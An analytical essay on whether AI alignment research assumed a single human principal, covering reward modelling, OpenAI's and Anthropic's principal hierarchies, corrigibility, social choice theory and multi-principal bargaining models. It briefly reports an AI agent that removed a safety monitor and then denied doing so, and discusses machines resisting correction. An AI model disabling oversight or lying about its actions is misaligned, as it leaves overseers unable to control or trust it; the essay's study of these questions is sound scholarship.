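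Their method follows from these assumptions. The user gives feedback on what the agent does, for instance by scoring it or by choosing the better of two attempts. A program called a reward model learns from this feedback to predict the user's judgments. The agent then uses reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the reward model. For tasks too complicated for a person to judge, agents trained in the same way on simpler tasks would help the user evaluate the results, and the process could repeat for harder and harder tasks.

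Leike and colleagues are unusually open about what they leave out. They describe their subject as "aligning a single agent to a single user" and exclude questions about whose preferences an agent should serve, how to combine and trade off different users' preferences, and when the agent should disobey. They call these questions the "preference payload" and set them aside "despite their obvious importance". They assume a single principal to limit the scope of a technical project, so the assumption shouldn't be read as a view about whom AI should serve.

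They also claim that, given enough feedback, their approach is agnostic about the user's preferences and the ethical, legal or social framework. This is true in that a reward model can learn from anyone's judgments. But when two people give feedback, how they give it can decide whose wishes prevail.

Suppose Ana and Ben train a reward model for the heating by comparing pairs of settings, and both answer equally often. Ana always picks the colder setting and Ben the warmer one. Each setting wins half of its comparisons, so a model fitted to the pooled answers would give cold, mild and warm the same score. If Ana answers twice as often as Ben, the colder setting wins two thirds of the time, and the model would rank cold first. If they instead score each setting as in the earlier example, the averages are 5 for cold, 6.5 for mild and 4.5 for warm, so mild comes first. The couple's wishes are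 the same in all three cases but the results differ, so whoever designs the feedback has chosen how to combine those wishes, perhaps without noticing.

This framework also treats "the user" as one person who has the intentions, gives the feedback and receives the service. When a company trains a chatbot, it usually splits these roles between itself, the raters it pays and the customers who use the product.

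### When H is a company or a committee

Christiano's definition works better for an organization than one might expect. Suppose H is a delivery company and A handles its refunds. Company policy is to pay small claims without argument, but a branch manager tells A to refuse them all. A assumes the manager speaks for the company and refuses them. On the *de dicto* reading, A is still trying to do what the company wants but is mistaken about who can speak for it, just as the shopper was mistaken about apples. If A were better informed, it would check with head office.

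Anthropic applies this idea to itself. *Understanding Principals* (2026), the chapter of Claude's constitution on whom Claude serves, defines the company's decisions as those made through its official processes for legitimate decision-making. An employee who bypasses those processes does not speak for Anthropic. Bernheim and Whinston had treated a firm's shareholders as one principal for much the same reason.

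The idealized sense of "want" is harder to apply to a company. Christiano could ask what H would want if she understood her situation better, because H has a mind that can change as she learns. A delivery company's directors, staff and shareholders might change their minds in different directions. The company's procedures determine what it has decided, but not what it would decide on reflection, especially if some of the people involved have left by then.

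A divided committee without a settled procedure poses a worse problem. Ana, Ben and Chloe, whose votes on dinner formed a cycle, have no consistent wish as a group for A to follow. Good intentions won't solve this, and neither will learning more about the three of them, since A already knows their exact rankings.

Christiano touched on a related problem in his replies to Dai. He granted that "what H wants" might be vague enough to fit several different preferences. He also suggested that an AI system made of many agents can count as trying to do one thing if the agents have settled on an efficient compromise, meaning that no alternative would make some of them better off without making others worse off. Applied to H, this test would exclude very little. Cold, mild and warm are all efficient for Ana and Ben, because any change from one to another makes one of them worse off. If it were enough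 for A to pursue any preference that fits, an assistant that chose cold every night could count as aligned with the couple.

A voting rule restores a definite answer to what the committee wants, but an assistant that sets the order of the votes could still pick the winner without disobeying anyone, as in the household dinner example. The definition does not specify which order the committee wants. Christiano and Andrew Critch later argued about how much such cases matter.

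### Ranking the developer and the user

Christiano defines alignment relative to a particular person, H, so an AI can be aligned with one person and not with another. If the company that built a product and the customer who uses it want different things, the definition can describe the situation but doesn't specify which of them should be H. Companies that sell AI models have had to answer this question, and they have done so by ranking the parties.

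OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command and includes it in the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. When OpenAI introduced the first version in 2024, it used a mathematics tutor to illustrate a conflict between instructions. The developer, meaning the business that builds on OpenAI's model, tells the model to guide students with hints instead of giving them the full answer. A student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem step by step. The developer's instruction takes precedence, so the model should offer a hint.

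OpenAI reorganized the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values. The foundation is "faithfulness to human intent", and the others are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI says it made the change because models increasingly face situations their instructions don't address, and need to understand people's intentions and values to judge those situations well. The phrase "human intent" doesn't specify which human, but the chain of command does. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

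Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that this hierarchy is fundamentally the same as before. The Spec is still the only source of root-level rules, which neither developers nor users can override. Users can explicitly override user-level principles. Guidelines rank below those and are weak defaults that context alone can override.

The tutor case therefore has the same result in 2026. No root-level rule forbids giving a hint or giving the answer, so the developer decides. If the developer had said nothing about answers, the decision would have followed the student's request.

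The updated Spec does give more guidance on what an instruction means. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone “really” wants". The model should consider how a person might respond to more information or more time to think, and it can raise these points with them. It must not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. This is more cautious than Christiano's idealized "want" might suggest. If Fred asked such a model for box A, it would tell him that the diamond is in box B and let him choose. OpenAI intends the same approach for instructions from developers and from itself. The tutor might reasonably guess that the developer would not mind it confirming an answer the student has already worked out. That guess helps the tutor interpret the developer's instruction, but it gives the student's wishes no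 extra weight against the developer's.

People outside the conversation have no place in the chain, and the Spec protects them through rules about harm. Mowshowitz notes that in October OpenAI moved one of these rules, which says the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. He regretted the change, though he also passed on an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference.

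OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. In a March 2026 explanation of the Spec, OpenAI wrote that models should follow the chain of command even when some people disagree with the result. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Yudkowsky had also refused to let programmers write their own morality into a machine. He proposed giving the decision to everyone, whereas OpenAI gives most decisions to its customers and sets the limits itself.

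### Anthropic's looser hierarchy

Anthropic ranks three kinds of principal: itself, then operators, then users. Operators are the businesses and individuals who build on its models, and correspond to what OpenAI calls developers. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat an operator's instructions roughly as an employee treats instructions from a fairly trusted employer, and to treat a user as a fairly trusted adult member of the public. But they add that the ranking is not strict, because users have some protections that operators cannot remove. More generally, Mowshowitz sees OpenAI as relying on rules of action and Anthropic as relying on character and virtue.

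Claude would also give the student a hint. It should usually follow an operator's unexplained restriction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a legitimate reason for it, and a tutoring company has an obvious one for withholding full answers. By default, Claude should tell the student that it cannot give the full solution, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Operators may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them, so the operator's higher ranking would no longer count if the operator told Claude to convince students, falsely, that the problem has no solution.

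The legal scholar Yuval Shany reads Claude's constitution as generally putting Anthropic's interests ahead of those of operators and users, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. He credits the company for saying something so uncomfortable in public. The constitution does give Anthropic the highest authority, especially to oversee and correct Claude, and it asks Claude to consider legal, financial and reputational harm to the company. Beyond that, Askell and colleagues do not want Anthropic's interests to get special weight when Claude advises or helps people. Shany's reading therefore needs qualifying, because having authority over Claude is different from having one's interests put first, although Anthropic could use its authority to rewrite the constitution and give its interests priority.

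Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Two users of equal standing

A ranking settles conflicts between levels, but not conflicts within a level. Suppose a company builds the heating assistant on one of these models and gives it only the standing instruction to keep the household comfortable. Ana types that she wants the house cold, and Ben types that he wants it warm. Both are users, so the ranking doesn't determine whose request the assistant should follow.

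Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), a later instruction supersedes an earlier one at the same level if the two contradict each other. This is sensible when both come from one person, who has presumably changed her mind. But the rule also treats a couple like Ana and Ben as one person who keeps changing her mind, so whoever typed last gets their way. If Ben's message cancels Ana's, she can type hers again, and the temperature depends on who gives up first.

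Askell and colleagues do consider conversations with several users. An operator can tell Claude how to prioritize the users, or give them authority over different matters, so that one decides on a project's design and another on its budget. They compare this to how complex organizations work. Dividing authority works well when people have separate responsibilities, but it doesn't resolve Ana and Ben's disagreement, which is about the same thermostat.

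The operator could still choose a rule for them. It might let the account holder decide, make the couple take turns, or pick the setting with the highest total score. These are all methods of aggregation, and the couple would disagree about which is fair. Because the operator ranks above them, its choice would normally stand even if they both disliked it. If the operator gives no rule, the ranking doesn't determine what to do, so the model has to use its own judgment. It might be wise to propose mild, or to ask the two of them to agree before it changes the heating.

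### Serving a few people on purpose

Some researchers think a powerful AI should serve one person or a small group, at least at first. They know that other people matter, but they argue that such an AI is easier to build safely than one that tries to do right by everyone.

In a May 2024 post titled "Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI", Seth Herd argued that human values are very hard to specify in a precise and stable way, while following someone's instructions is a much simpler target. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. Herd argued that instruction-following also leaves room for mistakes, because if the training went slightly wrong, the people in charge could tell the machine to stop, question it about its reasoning and ask it to help with the repair. He wanted the machine to check with them before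 doing anything important, and explain how it understood the request and what the consequences would be. He also predicted that the people who build the first such machines will probably prefer ones that do what they say, so he thought the approach deserved study whether or not it was ideal.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, goes further. His 2024 essay series "Corrigibility as Singular Target" proposes making corrigibility the machine's only goal. The machine would see itself as a possibly flawed tool and concentrate on keeping its principal able to understand and correct it. Harms thinks adding other goals, even good ones, is a mistake. A machine that also cared about human happiness could have a reason to resist a correction that seemed likely to reduce it. A machine that is only approximately corrigible should help its principal find the remaining faults, so its errors ought to shrink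 over time. Christiano had suggested in 2017 that corrigibility might correct itself in this way. Nobody has yet demonstrated this self-correction in a machine much more capable than its overseers.

The main objection is that such a machine would serve a bad principal as well as a good one. Herd made a version of this objection himself in an August 2024 post about whether people would die even if they solved alignment. He argued that if many people control AIs that follow orders and can improve themselves, each has to worry that someone else will attack first. Because the first to attack may win outright, someone eventually will. Limiting the technology to a few people would reduce that danger but give them the extraordinary power that Soares and Fallenstein had warned about.

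Defenders can answer that a machine with good values of its own also depends on a small group, because somebody has to decide which values are good, and a mistake there may be impossible to undo. This is a strong argument for building machines that accept correction, but it does not show that the correction should come from one person. For the safety argument to hold, the machine must be able to tell whose correction counts. A single owner easily meets that requirement, but so does an institution with a reliable procedure for making decisions, even if it has a great many members. A quarrelling committee does not meet it, because its members may send the machine opposite corrections, and a machine with no values of its own would have no basis for choosing between them.

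## How common the assumption was, and the reasons given for it

Herd and Harms argued that a powerful AI should serve one person or a small group. Most other researchers who wrote about a single human did not defend the choice this way. A handful of well-known texts can't show how many people in the field made the same choice, but a few authors have tried to describe the field as a whole.

### Impressions and counts

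Critch and Krueger made the most specific claim in 2020, writing that much of the technical research on catastrophic risks from AI had dealt mainly with one human stakeholder and one AI system. They compared their report with five earlier research agendas and found that four do not directly address AI systems that serve several stakeholders: MIRI's 2014 agenda, a 2016 agenda on advanced machine learning systems, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), and the reward-modelling plan by Leike and colleagues. They thought the section on law and ethics in the fifth, a 2015 list of research priorities by Russell and colleagues, could count as doing so.

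Critch and Krueger's sample of five agendas is small, and they picked the agendas because their themes overlapped with those of the report. They also had a reason to look for a gap, since they were arguing for more work on several stakeholders. Their finding is still easy to check. Leike and colleagues openly restrict themselves to one user, and MIRI's 2014 agenda discusses whose preferences count mostly in its footnotes. But an agenda can leave out the case of several stakeholders without assuming that there is only one. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, such as a machine causing damage while it learns, and most of these could happen however many people the machine served.

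Gabriel and Ghazavi's *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) gives a similar impression, based on a survey of technical methods rather than a count of papers or people. It says that alignment research had tended to concentrate on "a single human operator", and names two kinds of exception: proposals that use social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual views into a group decision, and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

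Burden's 2023 history of the field defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. None of the four research directions it then describes as prominent is about serving several people. Two give a central role to one person. In debate, two AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge, and in iterated amplification a human checks an AI's work on small parts of a task. The other two don't need a principal. Interpretability studies how neural networks work, and embedded agency studies how an AI relates mathematically to its environment.

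The closest thing to a count is *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which sorts about 800 links by research agenda. It lists nine outputs under "Aligned to who?", its heading for technical work on the plurality of human values and cultures, and eight on aligning AI to a social contract. Together these are about 2% of the links. By comparison, it lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, a single technique for finding what a neural network represents.

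These figures are rough. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and a commenter pointed out that three titles in another section did not seem to exist. The number of outputs is also a poor measure of effort. The review lists 18 outputs for the routine tuning of language models' behaviour, which it estimates occupies more than 500 full-time staff. The other 98% of the links do not all assume one principal. Only five concern assistance games and similar assistants, fewer than the nine on plural values. The review supports the claim that few researchers worked directly on several principals, but neither it nor the other surveys counted how many assumed a single one.

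### Work that had many people in view

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020), which appeared online in 2017, seems to contradict these impressions. It says that "a major approach" to AI ethics is to design an AI that acts on the combined views of society. Baum was referring to Yudkowsky's proposal and to "bottom-up" ethics, in which a machine learns how to behave from the people around it, rather as a child does.

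But Baum also searched Google Scholar for earlier discussions of social choice in either body of work and found only one, a brief treatment from 2010. These researchers wanted machines to learn from many people, yet they had written very little about how to combine what those people think. Baum argued that designers have to decide whose views count, how to measure them, and how to aggregate them. They can't leave these decisions to the AI, because any procedure for deciding who gets a vote has to start with some voters. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

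Baum's example of a self-driving car shows that a machine can learn from many people without serving them all. The people in the car gain from driving fast, while nearly everyone else gains if the car uses less energy. One study Baum cites found that energy efficiency per mile could vary by 13% depending on how such cars were programmed. If every car learned its driving style from its own occupants, the fleet would learn from millions of people, but each car would still ignore everyone outside it. Baum later warned in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could also bias such systems by changing the society the systems learn from, in the extreme case through fertility policy or genocide.

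*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) asked whether any objective could correctly define what is good for a whole population. It reports a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showing that four reasonable-sounding conditions conflict. To illustrate with made-up numbers, let P be a population in which everyone has a very good life, worth 100.

- Raise everyone in P to 101, and add a huge number of people whose lives are worth 1, which is low but still positive. Adding worthwhile lives while making everyone else better off does not make things worse.
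- Now put everyone at 2. If the added group was large enough, this equal population is at least as good as the unequal one.
- Raise everyone from 2 to 3, which is clearly better.
- At least one very happy population is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. Let P be that population.

The first three steps imply that the crowd at 3 is better than P, but the last implies that P is at least as good as the crowd. So no scoring rule can satisfy all four conditions, just as no reward function could represent the household's votes on dinner.

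Eckersley recommends objectives that leave some comparisons undecided. At least two comparisons in such a cycle must be left undecided, because if only one were, the others would settle it by transitivity. When a machine reaches an undecided comparison, it could ask a human or look for a better option, though Eckersley concedes that no such strategy is ideal.

The paper is good evidence that alignment researchers considered people other than the user. But it concerns the many people a decision affects, not several principals in the narrow sense of people who give the machine instructions. A health service with a single director and a single objective would face the same difficulty.

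Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, come closest to rejecting the historical claim. They write that work on value alignment tends to combine the views of many people, though often implicitly or indirectly. This is compatible with what Gabriel and Ghazavi noticed, because a developer who pools ratings from hundreds of people has combined their preferences, perhaps while thinking of them all as "the user".

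Some later work explicitly models a group. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, take "the will of humanity" as the target and represent it as a table with a row for every human being. They say a machine would need a rule for turning this table into a decision, but they do not choose one. They also call the use of public deliberation to align AI "remarkably nascent".

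Many alignment researchers meant to benefit large numbers of people, not just one person, but before 2020 few had worked out what a machine should do when those people disagree.

### Even one person is hard to serve

The most common reason given in these texts is difficulty. Critch and Krueger write that making an AI system do "what even a single human wants" is still hard in many domains, and suggest that "perhaps for this reason" research had concentrated on that case. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) calls an individual human "the simplest case" and says even this is challenging. Gabriel and Ghazavi also think technical difficulty is part of the explanation.

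The argument for starting with one person has three premises: nobody can yet make a machine reliably do what one person wants, serving several people includes that task, and it makes sense to start with the simplest version of a problem. The first is well supported, and the second holds because a machine that can't learn what Ana wants can't balance her wishes against Ben's. But a method that works for one person may not extend to two. In an assistance game with one human, for example, the robot can treat her actions as reliable evidence of what she wants because she isn't competing with anyone else for its help.

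It is also doubtful that one person is the simplest case. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, mainly used examples with one person and one agent to compare six things that an AI might follow. Each of the first five has a problem:

- Instructions can be disastrous if the machine takes them literally, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold.
- Intentions can be misinformed or harmful.
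- Preferences revealed by behaviour may be malicious, or may be modest only because someone has got used to hardship.
- The preferences a person would have if rational and informed can still include a wish to hurt others.
- A person's interests might be best served by theft.

Gabriel concluded that AI should follow values, the sixth option, because interests alone do not determine how to weigh one person's claims against another's. He had started with one person for clarity, but he had to bring other people back in to explain why an AI should not simply do what is best for that person.

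A goal that everyone shares is sometimes easier to specify than one person's wishes. Critch and Krueger chose to write about preventing human extinction partly because people might agree more easily on what counts as extinction than on what benefits humanity. Telling a heating assistant to keep the pipes from freezing is probably easier than describing the temperature Ana would like at every hour of the day. Researchers who wanted an easy place to start could have begun with goals that people agree on.

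### If nobody can direct the machine

Yudkowsky left the question of whose values an AI should follow until later because he thought an uncontrolled AI, like the one in his smiley-face example, would be a disaster for everyone. Critch and Krueger give a similar reason why people who study extinction might begin with one human and one machine. If AI wiped out humanity, one could easily say that it had not done what people wanted, without having to specify which people.

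The reasoning is that a powerful machine nobody can direct will probably do something nobody wants, no matter whose values its builders meant to give it. Everyone therefore needs a way to direct such machines, even if they disagree about whose values should count. On this view, researchers should look for a way to do that and leave the choice of values for later.

The argument is strong for the kind of failure Yudkowsky had in mind, but many failures harm some people more than others. Gabriel and Ghazavi point to systems for analysing faces and diagnosing illness that have tended to work worse for women and for people who are not white. In such cases, it matters whom the builders had in mind from the start. Success may not benefit everyone either. If Ana wants to harm Ben, a machine she can direct perfectly may be more dangerous to him than one she can direct only poorly.

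The last step also doesn't follow. Everyone may need a way to direct machines, but the other question can wait until they have one only if there will be enough time left to answer it. Critch and Krueger expected other people to demand a share of control soon after one person could direct a powerful system. They described an optimistic view in which institutions would then work out how to use such systems safely. In support of it, they cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which banned the production of ozone-damaging chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the harm.

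They also described a pessimistic view, illustrated by the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which competing parties' trading algorithms contributed to a sudden collapse in prices. Neither example settles the matter. People can safely postpone the question of how to share control if they have 14 years to agree on an answer, but not if they have only an afternoon.

### Whether technical work can be kept separate

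Another argument for waiting is that the technical problem does not depend on the answer. Soares and Fallenstein, and later Leike and colleagues, suggested this about their own research plans. Gabriel uses the name "simple thesis" for the general idea that researchers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets people "load" whatever values they like later. He notes that its supporters sometimes take it to imply that the philosophical questions can wait.

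Gabriel replied that the way people build a machine may limit which values they can give it. Reinforcement learning produces machines that maximize a total over time, so it fits most easily with moral theories based on maximizing a total, such as utilitarianism. It fits less well with rights, which are claims an individual can make against everyone else, no matter how much the others would gain by ignoring them.

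Suppose an assistant runs the heating for a block of flats, and it must not turn off Ben's heating without his consent. The designer writes this into the reward function as a penalty of 100. If turning it off would benefit each of 60 neighbours by 2, the total gain of 120 exceeds the penalty, and the assistant turns it off. With a penalty of 10,000, it leaves Ben's heating on, but it also refuses a repair worth 50 to the neighbours if there is a 1% chance of interrupting Ben's supply, because it counts that risk as a loss of 100. No penalty makes the reward function treat Ben's right as most people would. Designers can instead constrain what the machine may do while it maximizes. Gabriel thought this was perhaps the most promising approach, but he noted that designers must specify the constraints completely in advance and that the machine tends to respect them only approximately.

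Learning the objective from people does not avoid the problem. Gabriel points out that someone still has to choose whose behaviour the machine should learn from, and whether to leave out people who behave badly. Eckersley adds that if the learned objective ranks every possible outcome, the impossibility theorems still apply to it. *Alignment of Language Agents* notes that different targets need different data, and that some data are more expensive or less reliable, so the choice of target can affect which technical methods will work.

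Gabriel concludes only that it "seems possible" that technical methods influence which values people can encode, and he thinks it would be good to build machines compatible with a wide range of values. His example of rights is somewhat weaker now than it was in 2020, because companies now write many of their rules for language models in ordinary words instead of numbers. For instance, Anthropic can write in Claude's constitution that operators may not turn Claude against its users.

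Some technical work can be separated from moral questions. For example, everyone needs to know whether a model is lying, whoever it works for. But learning from human feedback does raise moral questions, because designers have to decide who gives the feedback and how to combine it, as Ana and Ben's ratings of the heating showed. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, says that separating technical from moral questions is convenient for limiting a paper's scope but hides how they affect each other. This seems right, and it means the simple thesis is least reliable for reward learning, which the review describes as a main focus of the field.

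### Causes that nobody stated

Besides the reasons researchers gave, the mathematics they inherited may have led them to assume a single principal. Eckersley calls utility functions and their equivalents "a central tool in most current machine learning systems", and a Markov decision process has only one reward function. A researcher who wants to add people to such a model will find it easiest to add one. But the single objective that the mathematics requires doesn't have to be one person's. Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that engineers who wanted to build a moral theory into a machine tended to prefer versions of utilitarianism, which counts everyone's welfare. Inherited mathematics can explain why researchers seldom modelled disagreement, but not why they so often wrote about one person.

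Robotics offers a better explanation of the single human, at least for part of the field. In apprenticeship learning, which suits tasks such as moving a robotic arm, the system learns from one expert. Pieter Abbeel helped develop both this method and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, so the two share people as well as methods. The link is circumstantial, because the 2016 paper that introduced the cooperative version does not give this background as its reason for using one human. Robotics also doesn't always mean one demonstrator, since Gabriel describes another branch of inverse reinforcement learning that studies large sets of data about many people. And it can't explain Christiano's Hugh or MIRI's "programmers", which came from discussions about superintelligence.

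Researchers may also have wanted to avoid taking political sides. Seth Baum suggests that some designers would rather not think about ethics and so "pass the buck" to society, and he cites Stuart Russell's observation that the AI field had shown little interest in its social effects. Critch and Krueger similarly note that computer scientists had no culture of writing about the harm their work might do. This reluctance could explain why researchers postponed the question of whose values should count, but it doesn't explain on its own why they assumed a single principal. Someone who doesn't want to take sides can defer to one user or to the whole of society, and Baum uses this reluctance to explain why designers let a machine learn from everyone.

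Christiano's own account of how he came to use the word "alignment" is more direct evidence for one small part of this history. Similar first-hand accounts of how the early formal papers were written would be better evidence of why they model one human than anything in the papers themselves.

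## Putting a second human into the formal models

A formal model with two humans needs a second reward function, and it also has to account for how the two people interact with the machine. They may expect different things to happen, and each may have a reason to mislead it. Researchers at Berkeley worked on both problems between 2017 and 2020.

### Principals who disagree about the facts

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) asks how two parties could agree on what a machine they own together should do. The parties might be a couple with a domestic robot or two nations with an extremely powerful AI system. If they can't agree, each may get its own machine, and two nations racing to build theirs would have less time to make them safe. Critch wanted to make sharing more attractive, so the paper is about what both parties would agree to, which may differ from what would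 be fair to them.

Critch assumed that the parties would look for a Pareto optimal policy, meaning one that nobody can improve for one principal without making it worse for another. Harsanyi's theorem suggests maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities, but it assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), writers on alignment usually appeal to this theorem when they argue for combining people's preferences, so the assumption matters. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out what happens when people's probabilities differ.

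Suppose Ana and Ben decide in November how their assistant should heat the house on New Year's Eve. As before, Ana values cold, mild and warm at 10, 6 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 7 and 9. Ana thinks there is an 80% chance of snow in December, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. Snow doesn't change either person's preferences, but they can still agree to make the temperature depend on whether it snows.

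| Rule | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|
| Mild whatever happens | 6 | 7 |
| Cold if it snows, warm if it doesn't | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 |

Both of them prefer the bet, but no assistant that adds up their utilities with fixed weights would carry it out. With equal weights, it would choose mild whether or not it snows, and no other pair of weights would make it choose cold in one case and warm in the other.

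Critch and Russell give an example in which two people disagree about what colour a cake will be. Half the cake is worth 20 to each person, and the whole cake is worth 30. If each is 90% sure of a different colour, each expects a value of 27 from a rule that gives the whole cake to whoever is right, compared with 20 from an even split.

### How the weights move

Their theorem covers every policy that is Pareto optimal by the principals' own beliefs. For some pair of starting weights, the machine must always choose the action that maximizes

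w(Ana) × P(Ana) × E(Ana) + w(Ben) × P(Ben) × E(Ben).

Here w is a person's starting weight, P is the probability they gave in advance to everything the machine has since observed, and E is the utility they would now expect from the action under their own beliefs.

If Ana and Ben start with equal weights and it snows, their weights become 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. Cold scores 4 × 10 = 40, mild scores 4 × 6 + 7 = 31 and warm scores 9, so the assistant chooses cold. If it doesn't snow, the ratio is 1 to 4, and the assistant chooses warm, which scores 36 against 34 for mild and 10 for cold. Both choices match the bet in the table.

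The shifts accumulate if the assistant keeps working for them. Suppose it snows, and then a second, independent event happens, to which Ana again gave a probability of 0.8 and Ben 0.2. The weights are now 16 to 1, so the assistant would take something worth 15 from Ben to give Ana something worth 1. If the second event doesn't happen, the weights become equal again.

The machine comes to favour the better forecaster without being programmed to. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto optimal policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum of the utilities the principals expect at the start. Each principal's expectation uses that principal's own probabilities, so Ana's utility if it snows is multiplied by 0.8 in the sum, while Ben's is multiplied by only 0.2. Once it has snowed, only those terms matter, and Ana's weight relative to Ben's is four times what it was at the start. If both had given snow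 the same probability, the ratio of their weights would not have changed, and Harsanyi's fixed weights would have been correct.

Both accept the arrangement in advance because each thinks the other will probably lose. If another bet would appeal to both of them, the policy is not yet Pareto optimal, and they can improve it by adding that bet.

### The loser's regret

If it snows, Ben gets nothing on New Year's Eve instead of the 7 he could have had. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) studied how such a loss looks to the loser while the machine is still running. They simulated an agent on a small grid with two principals, an optimist and a pessimist, who each wanted it to reach a different goal. The optimist believed that every move would succeed, while the pessimist believed that each move had a 20% chance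 of taking the agent to the wrong square.

In a world where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for the pessimist's goal, then turned round after eight moves and went to the optimist's. The optimist had been certain of those eight successes, while the pessimist had given them a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the optimist's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In a world where moves could fail, the first one did. The optimist had considered this impossible and so lost all influence at once.

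Desai and colleagues then ran 100 simulations from each point on the agent's path to estimate what the losing principal would still expect to gain. The pessimist's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. The optimist's expectations collapsed after the first failed move. Desai and colleagues point out that a party in this position may want to end the cooperation.

Their model doesn't cover what would happen next, because the principals do nothing after choosing the policy. In a real household, Ben could unplug the assistant in January. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could lead to more successful negotiations if the parties remain willing to honour them once the bets are settled, which is a demanding condition for nations.

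### How much the theorem recommends

Ana gains from the bet only if the chance of snow is above 60%, and Ben gains only if it is below about 22%, so no single probability makes the bet good for both. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) calls a consensus "spurious unanimity" when people reach it only because they disagree about both the facts and what they want. A friend who cared equally about Ana and Ben, and had one view of the weather, would choose mild for them, since its total of 13 is higher than the bet's at any probability of snow. The theorem is therefore better evidence about what two informed bargainers would agree to than about what a machine should do for them.

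It may not predict real bargains well either. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper by Desai and colleagues in 2018, called the idea "conceptually genius" but doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality. The reviewer wrote that in practice people often prefer a fair result to an efficient but unfair one. The reviewer also thought people might be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work.

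The method does not always discourage false forecasts, as the heating example shows. Another reviewer thought it would at least do that, because principals gain influence when their model explains the observations well. Suppose Ana says 70% instead of 80%. If it snows, her weight is still enough for the assistant to choose cold. If it doesn't, the weights are 0.3 to 0.8, and cold, mild and warm score 3, 7.4 and 7.2, so the assistant chooses mild instead of warm. By her real beliefs, Ana expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 instead of 8. Ben's expectation falls to 5.6, so he would have done better with mild whatever the weather.

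Critch had already listed the incentive to misreport beliefs and utilities as an unsolved problem, along with problems in the bargaining itself. A machine that ignores Ben completely is Pareto optimal, because any change that helped him would hurt Ana. The parties therefore also need a way to choose starting weights that leave each of them better off than they would be without a deal.

The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and have stopped revising their own, which Critch and Russell call critical. If Ben says 20% because he has seen a forecast that Ana hasn't, she should change her estimate before she bets against him. Critch suggested she might give up some of her weight in exchange for his information.

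### A game that is no longer fully cooperative

In these models, the machine knows what each principal wants, whereas in an assistance game it starts out not knowing. The 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning suggested extending the game to groups, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) did so. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell helped write both papers.

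Each of N humans now has a private reward function. The robot maximizes a social welfare function, a rule that turns everybody's rewards into one number, such as their sum or the reward of the worst-off person. The robot has this rule from the start but has to learn the rewards from what people do.

With several humans, the robot maximizes the sum of their rewards, while each human tries to maximize their own. Ana, who prefers cold to mild, can therefore get the robot to choose cold instead of mild by understating how much she likes mild.

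Ben can lie too. If both of them report mild as worth 0, and Ben reports warm as worth 10, then cold and warm tie at 10. If the assistant breaks the tie with a coin toss, Ana gets 5 on average and Ben gets 4.5, whereas honest reports would have given them 6 and 7. The assistant still combines their rewards by the same rule, but the false reports lead it to a worse choice for both of them.

### What Gibbard's theorem rules out

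Changing the rule doesn't easily solve the problem. In 1973, the philosopher Allan Gibbard studied what he called straightforward procedures, in which each person always has a best strategy, whatever the others do. He proved that if people may have any preferences, a straightforward procedure that involves no chance must either let one person decide or limit the possible outcomes to two. Fickinger and colleagues applied this theorem to robots that learn from several people's demonstrations.

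An assistant that always obeys Ana gives neither her nor Ben a reason to lie, and neither does a vote that can only end in cold or mild. Gibbard extended his result to lotteries in 1978, and Fickinger and colleagues applied that extension to assistants too. If the assistant tossed a coin to decide whether Ana or Ben chooses, both would choose honestly, but they would again average 5 and 4.5.

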